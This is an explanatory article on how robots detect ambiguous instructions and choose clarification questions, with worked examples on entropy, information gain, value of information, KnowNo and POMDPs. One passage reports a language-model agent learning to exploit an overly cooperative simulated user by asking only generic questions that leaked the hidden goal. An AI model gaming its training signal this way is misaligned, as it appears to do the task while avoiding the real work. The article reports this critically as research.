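# How Robots Choose and Word Clarification Questions in Embodied Dialogue

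## How a robot gets from an unclear instruction to a question

Embodied dialogue is conversation between a person and an embodied agent, which is a real or simulated robot that perceives a physical scene and acts in it. The person typically gives an instruction in everyday language, such as to fetch an object or clear a table. When the agent cannot tell what the person wants, it can ask a clarification question to find out what the instruction meant or to get information it needs for the task. *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012) describes an early system that estimated how uncertain the robot was about which things around it each phrase of a command referred to. The robot asked about the most uncertain phrases, then combined the command, the question and the answer in a single probabilistic model.

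### Why a clear instruction can leave a robot unsure

Someone who says "Bring me the mug" usually has one mug in mind and no reason to think that the words fall short. The robot has only the words and what its cameras show. Suppose that it sees four mugs:

| Mug | Colour | Size | Place | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | small | counter | 0.4 |
| B | blue | small | table | 0.3 |
| C | blue | large | table | 0.2 |
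| D | red | large | sink | 0.1 |

Each mug is a candidate goal, one of the things the instruction could mean in the present scene. The last column shows the robot's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the candidate goals. The numbers are invented, but a robot might arrive at them because the counter is nearest to the speaker and people seldom want a mug out of the sink.

The same sentence would be clear in a kitchen with one mug, so ambiguity depends on both the words and the scene. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point with a benchmark of 22,081 instructions set in 703 scanned indoor scenes. "The chair" is ambiguous in a room with several chairs, while "the chair by the window" may not be. Of the instructions that annotators judged ambiguous, 46% resembled the mug case, in which a plain class name fits several objects. Others were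 ambiguous because of a loose adjective ("the nice book"), a spatial term whose meaning changes with the viewpoint ("to the left of"), or the verb, since "deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. These shares are weak evidence about everyday speech, because the researchers had a language model write about a third of the instructions specifically to cover each type.

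Sometimes the instruction lacks a detail. In *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023) asked people to build something for a minute in a Minecraft-like world and then write an instruction for it. A second person had to either follow the instruction or mark it as unclear and ask a question. One writer put "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally", and the reader asked "Which color blocks?" The writer knew the colour, having just placed the blocks. Instructions with "this" or "that" can leave out even more. "Bring me that" gives a household robot neither the class of the object nor any feature to look for (*Take That for Me*, 2025).

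How often an instruction is unclear depends heavily on who is talking to whom. Readers in the Minecraft study marked 13% of 8,136 instructions as unclear. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of homes and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot there; 32.4% lacked context the robot would need. That figure includes questions that no clarification could make answerable, such as what is inside a closed box when the robot can only look, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

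The third source of trouble is the robot's perception, which, as Tellex and colleagues noted, may be much more limited than its human partner's. Sometimes the robot should move to get a better look instead of asking a question. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clear instruction, "Pick up the toy car from under the table", when the car is out of the robot's view. They call this missing knowledge uncertainty, and distinguish it from ambiguity, where the words fit several things, and vagueness, where a term has no sharp boundary ("Clean this table thoroughly"). Much of the literature uses the three terms interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell which problem a given method addresses.

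### Whether to ask and what to ask

Mohanty and colleagues treat "when to ask" and "what to ask" as two separate tasks. In the first, a system predicts whether an instruction gives enough information to do the job. In the second, it finds the right question for an instruction already known to be unclear. The division is useful because a robot may stop at the right moment but ask a useless question, or have excellent questions available but never ask them.

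Never asking seems to be the more common failure in current vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them. The six models together held back 41.3% of the time when the instruction named an object that was not there. When several objects fitted the words, as with the mugs, they held back 2.6% of the time and mostly just picked one. Wu and colleagues found something similar with questions about a scene. When several objects fitted the description, the best of their six models declined to answer about 11% of the time, compared with 89% for people.

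Prompting changes this a good deal. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy of holding back, along with examples, one robotics model's score rose from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of the tasks. However, every instruction in their benchmark called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often the prompted model would interrupt someone who had been clear.

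One common method for detecting that a robot is unsure puts a threshold on entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a belief is: *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the candidate goals. Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and 2 bits when four goals are equally likely. The mug belief has an entropy of about 1.85 bits, close to that maximum, so a robot with a threshold of 1 bit would ask. The other method uses a prediction set. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known example, KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The researchers use a few hundred example scenarios with known correct steps to set a cut-off score, so that the options above it include the correct one at a rate the user chooses, such as 85%. The robot acts if one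 option clears the cut-off and asks if several do. If it is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal and a plastic bowl are on the counter, it should find both bowls in the set and ask which one to use. With a cut-off of 0.15, the mug belief would leave A, B and C in the set.

Ding and colleagues object that methods of this kind infer ambiguity from the model's internal state, when a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction and hesitant about a clear one. KnowNo's statistical guarantee partly answers this objection. It holds however poor the model's scores are, because poor scores lead to larger sets and more questions. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with a weaker one raised the share of cases in which the robot asked for help from 67% to 86%. When a robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, Ren and colleagues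 measured 74% task success with KnowNo and 38% with no help. However, the guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, so it does not cover a robot that has failed to see the fourth mug.

The choice of a question, which is the subject here, begins once the agent knows that it is unsure.

### From a belief to a question and back

In full, the process has seven steps, and the four mugs are enough to show them all.

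1. The agent lists the candidate goals. Here they are objects; in KnowNo they are possible next actions. A goal missing from the list is a serious problem, since questions that only separate the listed goals cannot lead to it. KnowNo's fifth option exists for this case.
2. It proposes questions, for instance one for each property that its vision system can recognise (colour, size, place). A language model can also write them freely.
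3. It predicts the answers. For this it needs an answer model, an estimate of what the person would reply to each question under each candidate goal. To "Which colour is it?" the person should say "red" if they want A or D, and "blue" if they want B or C.
4. It scores the questions, often by expected information gain, which is the average drop in entropy that a question would bring.
5. It words the winning question. The score belongs to a distinction, such as red against blue, but the person hears a sentence, and some sentences are easier to answer than others.
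6. It interprets the answer. "Blue" rules out A and D. The remaining probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2, rescale to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.
7. It acts or asks again. Fetching B now would be wrong four times in ten, so another question ("The large one or the small one?") looks worthwhile.

Few systems carry out all seven steps separately. KnowNo does not propose and score questions. It turns the prediction set into a sentence and asks the person to choose. *HELPER-X* (2024) describes a household agent that asks when the location of a required object is unknown and when it has seen several objects of the same kind. A language model told to "ask a clarifying question" may go from the instruction to the finished sentence in a single step. This is convenient, but if the question is bad, it is hard to tell whether the model missed a mug, wrongly predicted the person's reply or phrased the question badly.

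### The forms a question can take

Questions differ in specificity, meaning how narrowly they are put, from "What do you mean?" at one end to "Is it this mug?" at the other. Five forms recur in the literature. Suppose that the person wants mug C, the large blue one:

| Form | Example | Possible reply | Mugs that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Is it the mug on the counter?" | "No." | B, C, D |
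| Attribute | "Which colour is it?" | "Blue." | B, C |
| List of options | "The small red one, the small blue one or the large blue one?" | "The large blue one." | C |
| Open | "Which mug do you mean?" | "The one I always use." | all four, unless the robot knows the habit |
| Request to rephrase | "Could you say that another way?" | "The big mug, please." | C, D |

These replies are only examples. An open question might have drawn the reply "the big blue one on the table", which would have resolved the ambiguity at once, whereas a "no" to a yes/no question only rules out what the question named. Asking the person to rephrase makes most sense when the robot may have misheard, because the request doesn't show which part of the instruction caused the problem.

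In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021) put 22 people in the robot's place. The participants steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft and put away tools with invented names, such as "megaband module", while typing messages to a commander. Half of all their messages were questions with words like "which", "what" or "where", which included both attribute questions and open ones. Yes/no questions made up 15% and lists of options 3%. The researchers had expected about three questions per ambiguity, one for each property that distinguished tools of the same type, but people needed 1.72 on average. They asked about colour more than any other feature, even though only half of the objects varied by colour.

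This suggests that broad questions come naturally and work well between people, but I would not use the percentages to decide what the robot should ask in the mug scene.

The tools had made-up names, so participants often did not know what they were looking for. A person who can see four mugs may well find it quicker to point at one and ask, "This one?"

### Simulated users

Training a robot to ask questions can take many thousands of answers, so much of the research replaces the person who would answer with an oracle, a program that answers from the simulator's true state. An oracle can supply as many answers as training needs and can answer in the same way for every method under comparison. Recorded conversations, such as those in TEACh, a dataset of people directing one another through simulated household tasks, cannot fully replace an oracle because they contain no answers to questions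 that nobody asked at the time. *DialFRED* (2022), a benchmark of household tasks on which an agent may ask for help, provides both an oracle and 53,000 questions and answers from human annotators.

Newer oracles often run on a language model with private instructions. In its tests on ambiguous text questions, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives the model a statement of what the user meant. The model answers in one sentence from that statement and dismisses any question the statement does not cover. The simulated user in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) starts with a deliberately vague request, say for an "eating utensil", and names the wooden chopsticks only under set rules. Working in a physical scene adds a complication, because this program identifies objects by internal codes while the robot works from camera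 images. The researchers had to add a text description of what the robot had seen before the two could talk about the same objects.

An oracle also answers more reliably than most people. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, presents its oracle as a test of whether an agent can obtain missing information when a truthful source is available, not as an imitation of a real user. Because the oracle always answers truthfully, it overstates what real people would provide, but the benchmark's limit of one exchange understates what a longer conversation could recover. KnowNo's experiments also assume that the human helps faithfully, whereas a real person might call the blue mug green or forget that there are two mugs.

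A simulated user that is too helpful can also spoil the training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which studied language-model agents without bodies, reports that a cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal when asked generic questions, such as whether it had anything to add. A person who thought "Bring me the mug" was clear would probably just answer no to such a question. The agent soon learned to ask little else, and the researchers had to switch to a stricter simulated user for training.

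## Scoring questions by expected information gain

Expected information gain scores a question by how much its answer should reduce the entropy of the robot's belief, so the calculation starts with the current entropy.

Entropy is average surprise. Learning that a goal with probability *p* is the right one carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, which is 1 bit if *p* is one half and 2 bits if it is one quarter. In the kitchen with four mugs, learning that the person wants D, the mug in the sink, would carry 3.32 bits. The robot gives D a probability of 0.1, so D adds 0.332 bits to the average. Mugs A, B and C add 0.529, 0.521 and 0.464 bits, so the entropy is 1.846 bits.

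This total, 1.846, is also a lower bound on the average number of truthfully answered yes/no questions needed to identify the mug. The best sequence here is "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?", stopping as soon as one mug is left. It averages 1.9 questions.

### Two formulas for the same quantity

Call the goal *G* and the person's answer *Y*. Before asking question *q*, the robot uses its answer model to work out how likely each answer is: *p*(*y*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *g*) *p*(*g*), summed over the goals. For each possible answer it then works out the belief it would hold afterwards, by Bayes' rule: *p*(*g* | *y*) = *p*(*y* | *g*) *p*(*g*) / *p*(*y*). The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

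EIG(*q*) = *H*(*G*) − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(*G* | *Y* = *y*)

The average matters because a single answer can leave the robot less sure than before. Suppose one mug has a probability of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, which gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. If the robot asks about the most likely mug and hears "no", the other two become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Averaged over the possible answers, though, the information gain is never negative.

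The second formula comes from writing the joint entropy of goal and answer in two ways. It equals *H*(*G*) + *H*(*Y* | *G*), and it also equals *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*G* | *Y*). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

EIG(*q*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *G*)

Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information of goal and answer. By this measure, a good question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the goal. "Did you sleep well?" does not meet the second condition. If the robot considers yes and no equally likely, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. Knowing which mug the person wants would not help it predict the answer, so *H*(*Y* | *G*) is also one bit and the gain is zero.

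The second formula is also easier to use when people answer truthfully and each goal allows only one answer. *H*(*Y* | *G*) is then zero, and the gain is just the entropy of the predicted answer. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for language-model agents without bodies. Each question then divides the candidate goals into non-overlapping groups, one per answer, and the robot adds up the probabilities in each group to get the probability of that answer. People sometimes answer wrongly or don't know, which makes *H*(*Y* | *G*) positive and the gain smaller.

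### Five questions about four mugs

With truthful answers, the calculation for the mugs fits in a small table:

| Question | Groups that the answers separate | Bits left on average | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is it?" | A / B, C / D | 0.485 | 1.361 |
| "Which colour is it?" | A, D / B, C | 0.846 | 1.000 |
| "Is it A?" | A / B, C, D | 0.875 | 0.971 |
| "Is it small?" | A, B / C, D | 0.965 | 0.881 |
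| "Is it B?" | B / A, C, D | 0.965 | 0.881 |

The first row shows how both formulas work. The answers "on the counter" and "in the sink" each leave one mug, so no uncertainty remains. "On the table" has probability 0.5 and leaves B and C with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, an entropy of 0.971 bits. The expected remaining entropy is therefore half of 0.971, or 0.485 bits. Subtracting this from the initial 1.846 bits gives an information gain of 1.361 bits. The second formula needs only the answer probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, whose entropy is also 1.361 bits.

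Asking where the mug is has the highest expected gain partly because it has three possible answers and the others have two. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that when all the candidates are equally likely, the best question with *n* possible answers divides them into *n* groups of equal size, for a gain of log₂ *n* bits. (Their text gives the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by *n*, which is the remaining entropy, not the gain.) More answers therefore allow more gain, and the limit is a question that lists every candidate: "The small red one, the small blue one, the large blue one or the large red one?" That question removes all 1.846 bits, so a robot that maximised only gain would always ask it, whether the list had four items or forty. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject such questions because the person has to examine every option. They prefer a small set of possible answers that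 splits the candidates evenly, based on a judgement about people that the formula doesn't include.

The score also depends only on the next answer. Among the yes/no questions, "Is it red?" has the highest gain, a full bit, but it always leaves two mugs, so the robot has to ask a second question. "Is it A?" has a slightly lower gain but begins the sequence that averages 1.9 questions. The difference is tiny here, and planning several questions ahead takes much more computation.

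### When equal information is not equally useful

"Is it small?" and "Is it B?" each have an expected information gain of 0.881 bits. But suppose the robot can ask only one question before it must fetch a mug. After hearing the answer, it will fetch the most likely remaining mug.

If the robot asks "Is it small?", it fetches A after a "yes" and C after a "no". It therefore succeeds when the person wants A or C, with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it asks "Is it B?", it fetches B after a "yes" and A after a "no", and succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The size question leaves the two most likely mugs together, so the robot still has to guess between them.

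A small change to the belief can make the two scores rank the questions in opposite order. If one percentage point moves from B to C, leaving them at 0.29 and 0.21, "Is it small?" now brings more information than "Is it B?" (0.893 bits against 0.869) but has a lower chance of success (0.61 against 0.69).

The quantity that tracks success is the expected value of information. It is the worth of the best action after the answer, averaged over the answers, minus the worth of the best action now:

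EVI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) max E[*U*(*u*, *G*) | *y*] − max E[*U*(*u*, *G*)]

Here *u* is an action, *U*(*u*, *G*) is how good that action is if the goal is *G*, and each maximum is over the actions. If the right mug is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the robot's expected utility is 0.4 if it asks nothing. Asking where the mug is raises this to 0.8, so the question is worth 0.4. The colour question, "Is it A?" and "Is it B?" are each worth 0.3, although their information gains differ, and the size question is worth 0.2.

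The value of information includes *U*, so it can also reflect how bad a mistake would be. A robot about to use a microwave has much more reason to distinguish a metal bowl from a plastic one than to distinguish between two plastic bowls, even if the probabilities, and therefore the expected information gain in bits, are the same in both cases.

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) scores questions this way for a manipulation robot that follows spoken instructions accompanied by pointing and may ask one yes/no question before it acts. A vision-language model checks each candidate target for attributes such as colour, size, shape and relative position. The robot can ask about any attribute that only some candidates have, unless the instruction already mentioned it. To score a question, it computes the probability that it would act on the right target after a truthful answer, multiplies this by the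 reward for success and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the highest-scoring question if that score is higher than the score for acting at once.

This robot can ask only one question, so the value of information seems clearly the better score. The case for information gain is stronger when a robot can keep asking, since entropy then gives a rough idea of how many more questions it will need. Information gain also doesn't require an estimate of how bad each mistake would be, which a household robot may not have.

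### Finding the uncertain phrase in a command

"Bring me the mug" has one unknown, but "Put the pallet on the truck" has several: which pallet, which truck and what movement the person means. Tellex and her group at MIT, who worked on commands for a robotic forklift, needed a belief for each part of the sentence.

Their system parses the command into phrases and builds a grounding graph, a probabilistic model with the same structure as the sentence. Each phrase gets a variable for its grounding, meaning the object, place, path or event it refers to. A second true-or-false variable records whether that grounding fits the words. Because the model follows the sentence, phrases constrain one another, and what the robot knows about the truck can affect which pallet it considers likely. The researchers trained the model on natural-language commands, such as "Place a second pallet of tires on the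 trailer," paired with robot actions. Annotators had linked phrases in the commands to things in the scene.

The group first worked on understanding answers. *Toward a Probabilistic Approach to Acquiring Information from Human Partners Using Language* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012), a short technical report, describes how the forklift combined a command, a question and a reply, such as "Pick up the pallet", "Which one?" and "The one near the truck." The system builds a graph for each. A classifier trained on the group's own data then decides which phrases refer to the same thing, here "the pallet", "which one" and "the one". The system merges their variables into one and runs inference on the combined graph, so "near the truck" counts as evidence about the pallet in the original command.

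The classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.889 on held-out commands and 0.793 on dialogues that included questions and answers. Merging changed the robot's interpretation of 31 phrases in the test commands. Thirteen changes replaced a wrong object with the right one, often by working out what "it" referred to in a sentence like "Place it on the truck." Many of the rest replaced one wrong object with another or involved phrases that remained ambiguous after merging, and some were plain errors, such as confusing left and right.

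These results are only weak evidence of how well the forklift would do in conversation. The test used commands in which one phrase referred back to another, and the researchers supplied correct parses instead of using a parser that might fail. They report one example dialogue for the complete process. The robot was told to pick up "the pallet" and slightly favoured a pallet of tyres. It asked "Which one?", heard "The one that has boxes", and switched to the correct pallet.

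Later in 2012, Tellex and colleagues presented a system that chooses which question to ask by finding the most uncertain phrase in the command. If "the pallet" could mean either of two pallets, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and there is only one truck, "the pallet" has an entropy of 0.993 bits and "the truck" has zero. The robot should ask about the pallet, because a general request to rephrase the command would waste the person's effort on words the robot had already understood.

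The phrase with the highest entropy is not always the best one to ask about, because the information gain also depends on how much the answer will reveal. Suppose "the crate" in a command is equally likely to refer to any of eight crates, and "the truck" to either of two trucks. The crate phrase has 3 bits of entropy and the truck phrase has 1. An open question about the crate might remove all 3 bits. But if the robot can only point at something and ask "This one?", the question removes on average 0.54 bits for a crate and 1 bit for a truck, so the robot should ask about the truck.

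Deits, Tellex and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, closed this gap by choosing the type of question together with its subject to maximise the expected reduction in entropy. Systems of this period could, for example, ask a yes/no question about an object or a general one such as "What do the words 'the pallet' refer to?" People answered in their own words, and the robot merged each answer into the graph as before. With this method, the robot understood commands more accurately than in the group's earlier work and asked fewer questions than with the simpler selection strategies the researchers tested. The comparison with other selection strategies is more relevant here, because almost any sensible question should improve on asking nothing.

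The 2012 technical report adds that the best question depends partly on which answers the robot can understand. A robot that confuses left and right gains little from asking where the pallet is, however clearly the person replies. In the formula, *Y* should therefore stand for the answer as the robot will interpret it.

The same approach works when the unknown is a place. Hemachandra and Walter apply it to a robot that learns the layout of a building on a guided tour. After its guide says "The kitchen is down the hallway", the robot can ask "Are we in front of the kitchen?" Their algorithm weighs the expected drop in entropy against a penalty for each question.

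### Where the probabilities come from

Every score so far depends on the belief, which the systems above obtain in different ways. The forklift's belief came from a model trained on commands that someone had to collect and annotate, and the model covers the kind of language and objects in that data.

Lu and colleagues avoid this training by taking confidence scores from a general vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model draws a box around each object the person might mean and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Separately, the robot estimates how well the person's gesture fits each point in the scene, allowing for errors in the person's aim and in its own reading of the hand. It multiplies the two scores, keeps the highest result for each object, and rescales these scores to sum to 1.

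In the mug example, suppose the person waves towards the table, a gesture three times as likely if they want a mug there as if they want one elsewhere. The belief becomes 0.20 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.05 for D. Its entropy falls only slightly, to 1.72 bits, but the ranking of the questions changes a lot. "Is it B?", which had tied for last, now ranks first with an expected gain of 0.993 bits, just ahead of asking where the mug is. The size question now beats the colour question, because the gesture has already made it likely that the mug is blue.

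The third option is to treat all candidates as equally likely, as *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) does. When the robot receives a request such as "bring me a drink", a vision-language model finds the drinks and lists six attributes of each. Each of the *N* drinks starts with probability 1/*N*, so the gain of an attribute depends only on how many drinks share each value. The robot asks about the attribute with the highest gain, removes the drinks that do not match the answer, and repeats the calculation.

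Assigning equal probabilities produces many ties between questions. For the four mugs, a question about colour and a question about size would each gain exactly 1 bit, so the robot needs another way to choose. Terashima and colleagues use a ranking of attributes from a survey of what people find easy to remember. Assuming equal probabilities also ignores anything the robot knows about mugs in sinks. If the original probabilities were right, a robot that used them could have a 0.7 chance of success after asking about colour, but one that treats the remaining mugs as equally likely would pick at random and succeed half the time.

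Ignoring a model's probabilities can work better than using them when they are poor. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this in a ten-question version of Twenty Questions about animals. At each turn, a language model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five questions, and the program chose the question with the highest expected information gain. The researchers compared weighting the animals equally with weighting them by the probabilities the model had assigned. Equal weighting led to the right animal much more reliably. The researchers conclude that the model favours some animals for reasons unrelated to what the player has in mind.

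That comparison covered 15 target animals and involved no physical scene. A robot may have better grounds for favoring the nearest mug than a language model has for favoring certain animals, so the result supports little more than checking a belief against real cases before using it.

### When the probabilities are wrong

A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. About four in ten of the goals that a calibrated robot gives a probability of 0.4 are right. The expected gain and the expected value are averages over the robot's belief, so errors in the belief affect both.

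Overconfidence can stop the robot from asking at all. If it gives mug A a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, well below a threshold of 1 bit, so it fetches A without asking. This is the most damaging case because the robot never asks a question that could correct its belief.

A milder error distorts the forecast of how much a question will help. Suppose that the robot holds the original belief, from 0.4 for A down to 0.1 for D, when people in fact want each mug equally often:

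| Question | Success the robot expects | Success it would have |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is it?" | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| "Which colour is it?" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "Is it A?" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "Is it B?" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "Is it small?" | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The question about place is the most robust because only one of its answers, "on the table", leaves more than one mug. In the other rows, the robot relies on its belief to choose among the mugs that the answer did not separate. This is a reason to prefer questions that leave few candidates when the robot's probabilities may be wrong, even if the reply is longer.

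If the answers are truthful, a badly calibrated robot that keeps asking until one mug is left will still find the right one, because "blue" rules out the red mugs whatever probabilities they had. It may ask more questions than necessary. An overconfident robot, however, may stop asking too early and choose the wrong mug.

Lu and colleagues did not calibrate the vision-language model's scores because they thought this would need a huge dataset, and they acknowledge that the scores can be biased. On 100 real scenes, their combined belief identified the intended target better than every other method they tried, which supports adding the gesture model. But this result does not show whether the questions were well chosen. KnowNo needs only a few hundred examples because it calibrates only its cut-off. This does not turn the scores into probabilities that a robot could use to calculate expected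 gain.

### When the right goal is not on the list

Even truthful answers can lead the robot to the wrong mug if its list of candidates is incomplete. Suppose the person wants a fifth mug, a small blue one on the counter, hidden from the robot by the kettle.

The robot asks where the mug is, and the person truthfully says "on the counter". Only A fits, so the belief in A rises to 1, the entropy drops to zero, and the robot brings a red mug. If it had asked about colour and then size, the answers "blue" and "small" would have made it equally certain of B. Either dialogue is a complete success by the robot's measure because both reduce the entropy to zero.

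Asking "Which colour is it?" could have revealed that the hidden mug was missing from the robot's list. If the mug had been green, the answer would have matched nothing on the list. A yes/no question that divides the list in two can't reveal the omission, because "yes" and "no" each leave at least one candidate. The robot can keep splitting the list until one mug remains, and every answer will look consistent. Lu and colleagues' robot asks only this kind of question and assumes that the target is among the candidates.

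A robot can also create the problem by shortening its list. To simplify the choice, Lu and colleagues keep only the most likely candidates that together cover 90% of the belief. With the original mug probabilities, this removes D, the mug in the sink, and rescales the other three to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Someone who wanted D could not get it, whatever they answered. The robot would also overestimate its chance of success after asking "Is it red?", expecting 0.78 when the full belief gives 0.7.

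The usual remedy is to add a candidate that means "none of these", like the fifth option in KnowNo. If this candidate has a probability of 0.10 and the others are reduced in proportion, A has 0.36, B 0.27, C 0.18 and D 0.09. The probability of "none of these" rises to 0.16 after the person says "no" to A, to 0.27 after a "no" to B, and to 0.53 after a "no" to C, when D has 0.47. The robot then has good reason to ask whether the person means some other mug, whereas a robot with a closed list would conclude that the person means D and take it out of the sink.

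The extra candidate, "none of these", also needs an answer model, which is harder to build than one for a mug in plain view because the robot has to predict how someone would describe the colour of a mug it has never seen. If the robot assumes that red, blue and some other colour are equally likely for the unseen mug, the answer "blue" lowers the probability of "none of these" from 0.10 to 0.07, and "green" raises it to 1. The starting probability is also a guess unless the robot has a record of how often it overlooks things. If it is too low, the robot in effect treats its list of candidates as complete again, and if it is too high, the robot keeps checking for mugs that do not exist.

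Another remedy is to rebuild the list of candidates after every answer. In the animal game, Kobalczyk and colleagues had the language model produce 20 new animals at each turn, so a target missing from the first list could appear in a later one. To test these small samples, they counted how many animals on a separate list of 500 still fitted the answers after each turn. Questions chosen using the samples narrowed that list faster than questions the model wrote without them. A question that divides a varied sample evenly will often divide the larger set evenly too, even if the target is not in the sample.

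A robot can do something similar by looking around again after each answer, but it will find the fifth mug only if it moves to where it can see behind the kettle.

Published success rates can leave out cases where the robot fails to detect the target. Terashima and colleagues report that their method identified the target in 88.5% of cases on a dataset of 120 scenes from a university campus. When they built the dataset, they removed any object that the vision-language model had failed to detect, both from the robot's candidates and from the correct answers, and they corrected its mistaken detections and descriptions by hand. This reasonably let them test the choice of question separately from the quality of detection, but it also meant that the target was always on the list. In a real kitchen, the success rate would fall in line with how often the robot overlooks the object the person wants.

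## Weighing a question against its cost, a closer look or acting now

"Where is it?" has the highest expected gain of the five questions about the mugs, but the robot may still do better not to ask it. The person has to stop what they are doing, listen and reply. If the instruction was "Bring me the clean mug", the robot can look inside the mugs itself, and someone on the sofa may not know which one is clean anyway. The decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A robot that brings the wrong mug can go back for another, but it may not be able to recover a mug it has thrown away.

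When the robot will ask one question and then act, it can compare the cost of asking with the expected value of information. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the question is worth asking if

cost of asking < rise in the chance of success × (worth of success − worth of failure)

Asking where the mug is raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose asking subtracts 1 point. If the right mug is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, the question is worth 4 points, so the robot should ask. If swapping a wrong mug takes only a few seconds, fetching one might still be worth 8 points. The question is then worth only 0.8 points, so the robot should just fetch mug A. If a mistake loses 90 points because the mug ends up in the rubbish, the question is worth 40 points.

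### The mug scene as a POMDP

The rule covers only one question and leaves out the option of taking a closer look. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles both a series of questions and closer looks. It is a mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps and cannot see everything that matters.

| Part | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| State | Which mug the person wants, which the robot cannot see |
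| Actions | Ask a question, look, or fetch a mug, which ends the task |
| Observations | The person's reply, or what the camera shows |
| Observation model | How likely each observation is under each state; for questions, this is the answer model |
| Transition model | How actions change the state; here, asking and looking leave the person's wish alone |
| Rewards | 10 for the right mug, 0 for a wrong one, −1 for each question, −0.5 for each look |

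After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the belief *b* into a new belief *b*′, just as it does after an answer. If the action could change the state, the robot would apply the transition model first. Suppose the robot looks by turning its camera to see which way the person is facing. Someone who wants a mug on the table faces it with probability 0.75, and someone who wants another mug does so with probability 0.25. Seeing the person face the table is then as strong a clue as the wave towards it in the earlier example, and leads to the same belief: 0.20 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.05 for D. If the person is facing elsewhere, the probability of A rises to 0.60.

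The value of a belief is the total reward that the robot can expect from it if it chooses well from then on:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)]

*R*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible observations, and γ is a discount on later rewards, set to 1 here. Because *V* appears on both sides, the value of a question includes everything that the robot might do after hearing the answer. Four plans for the mugs compare like this:

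| Plan | Chance of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch A now | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Look, then fetch the likeliest mug | 0.525 | 4.75 |
| Ask where it is, then fetch | 0.80 | 7.00 |
| Ask where it is and, if it is on the table, ask which size | 1.00 | 8.50 |

Looking is better than fetching at once, but looking before a single question about place wastes half a point. Whichever way the person faces, the robot will still choose B if it hears "on the table", so the chance of success stays at 0.8. If the person is upstairs and each question subtracts 5 points, asking about place yields 3 points, and looking becomes the best of the four plans.

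### When the best single question is the wrong one

A greedy robot scores each action as if at most one question could come before the fetch, while a planning robot looks further ahead. The difference can matter even with four mugs. Suppose the robot considers each mug equally likely to be the one wanted and may ask at most two yes/no questions. Pointing at a mug and saying "This one?" costs 1, and a question about an attribute costs 1.5 because it takes longer to say.

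Any yes/no question that splits the four mugs raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, so a greedy robot points at a mug, because pointing takes less off the reward than asking. Three times in four the person says no, and three mugs remain. If the robot points again and gets another no, it has to guess between the last two. Overall, it picks the right mug 75% of the time, for an expected reward of 5.75. A robot that plans both questions together first asks "Is it red?", although this scores worse than pointing as a single question, and then points at one of the two mugs left. It always succeeds and earns 7.5.

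Greedy choice can also stop a robot from asking anything. With a penalty of 3 per question, fetching now is worth 2.5 and asking one question first is worth 2, so the greedy robot fetches. Two attribute questions would identify the mug for a total value of 4, but the first is worthwhile only if the robot also asks the second.

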